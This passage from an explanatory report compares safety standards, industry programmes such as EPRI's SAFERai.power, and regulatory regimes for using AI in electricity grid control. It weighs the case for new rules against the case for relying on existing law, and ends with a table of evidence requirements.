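A utility can combine role and class to see where its evidence must be strongest. If it moves the feeder's neural network from A to C by adding a conventional filter, it can apply IEC 61508 to the filter and needs to prove much less about the network. This works only if the filter is separate from the network and reads its own meter.

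TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements for companies to comply with. A more formal document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. According to ANSI, an AI standards committee and the committee behind IEC 61508 are writing it in a joint working group, and its subjects include industrial control systems. Even after publication, it would bind a utility only if a law, regulator or contract required it.

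### SAFERai.power and the NIST profile

The electricity industry is also writing its own evidence requirements. *SAFERai.power* describes a programme run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded American research organisation. The programme will sort uses of AI into tiers, with stronger safeguards as the consequences become more severe and the AI's authority increases. Its four levels of autonomy are advice, supervised action, "guarded autonomy" and exceptional autonomous use, which are close to the degrees of authority used for the solar feeder.

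Each important use would have an *AI System Risk File*, which EPRI calls a minimum evidence package. The file would state:

- the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations;
- where its data came from;
- how much autonomy it has and who oversees it;
- test results and the conditions for deployment;
- monitoring, incidents and the events that trigger a new assessment.

The supplier and the utility would provide separate evidence, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular setting. The supplier might show that the feeder controller works with cables of up to 0.12 ohms. The utility would have to show that its cable is within that limit, that its staff know when to intervene, and that the controller can change only what it is supposed to change.

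More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members. T&D World lists utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern California Edison, the grid operators PJM and MISO, the technology companies Microsoft and NVIDIA, and NERC. This membership gives the framework a good chance of wide use, and NERC's involvement could make it easier to turn parts of it into binding standards later. However, companies that sell or buy AI are also helping to set their own evidence requirements. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year depending on their size, and EPRI states that paying more doesn't give a member more influence.

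Participation in SAFERai.power is voluntary, and each utility's own reviewers and operators make the final decision. The first full version is due 13 to 18 months into the programme, and the complete toolkit in 2028. Until then, SAFERai.power is only a plan for collecting evidence about models.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which Montana's law mentions, organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It applies to every industry, so it doesn't include instructions for specific tasks such as testing a voltage filter. ANSI reports that NIST is developing a profile for critical infrastructure, which could make the advice more specific. ANSI also finds that no single standard yet covers all of AI risk assessment in operational technology.

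### The argument for acting now

Pendleton and colleagues argue in a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is building safeguards. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Protecting systems before they depend on AI would be cheaper than repairing them afterwards, and the large sums now going into AI could pay for it. They think this opportunity will be brief, because replacing a model becomes harder as more of a system relies on it.

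Experience with inverters and data centres supports the point about cost, since owners are now correcting settings in equipment that is already running. It is harder to measure how far adoption has outrun safeguards because, according to RAND Europe, there is no widely adopted method for assessing how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. The CSIS think tank found that AI on US grids is mostly at the pilot stage. The argument is therefore more urgent for forecasts and advice, which are already in use, than for direct control, although waiting for an accident would do the most harm in direct control.

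### The argument against new rules

Opponents of new rules can point out that existing law already punishes bad results. A utility must keep voltage within limits and the grid stable whether a person, a timer or a neural network makes the decisions. A special rule for AI could push companies towards conventional software that is just as dangerous and less well tested.

The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* warns that rigid checklists "become obsolete before the ink dries" and argues for flexible standards based on outcomes. It also raises the concern that heavy regulation would slow the adoption of AI that organisations depend on. The commentary is mainly about cyberattacks, but it does say that organisations cannot deploy autonomous tools without clear controls and recovery plans.

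The obsolescence argument is strong against a rule that prescribes a type of neural network or a particular test program. It is much weaker against a duty to record every override, test the fallback or report a model update, because these would remain useful whatever model came next. Rules about results also have a serious weakness for rare disasters, because a utility may comply with them for 20 years and then black out a region. A fine would come too late to prevent the blackout and might be far smaller than the damage.

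Lawsuits and insurance could provide some of the missing pressure, but for now they are uncertain too. According to Mondaq, courts might hold either the AI supplier or the power company responsible for a failure, and standard insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI.

### Where the gaps are

North America's binding grid rules require evidence about cybersecurity but not about a model's decisions. The EU's law requires evidence about decisions but lets providers assess themselves. The voluntary documents recommend many of the right kinds of evidence, but no one has to produce it. In the table below, "advised" means a company may ignore the recommendation, and "planned" means the details are still being developed.

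| Evidence or check | Nine-agency guidance | NERC standards | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | SAFERai.power | Aircraft approval | US nuclear licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | On bulk-grid companies | On providers and deployers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests before live use | Advised | Cybersecurity only | Required | Planned | Required | Required |
| Maximum failure rate | None | None for AI | None; provider declares accuracy | None published | Strict for catastrophic failures | No figure specific to AI |
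| Fallback or override | Advised | No AI-specific rule | Override and stop | Planned | Depends on the safety analysis | Separate protection systems |
| Monitoring in use | Advised | Mainly security | Required | Planned | Required | Required |
| Review after a model update | Advised | Cybersecurity only | If the change is substantial | Planned | Required for design changes | Prior approval for some changes |
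| Failure of many copies at once | Mentions cascades but sets no test | No AI-specific rule | No specific test | None published | Studied within each aircraft | Studied within each plant |
| Outside approval before use | No | No | No, for infrastructure uses | No | Yes | Yes, unless the change is minor |
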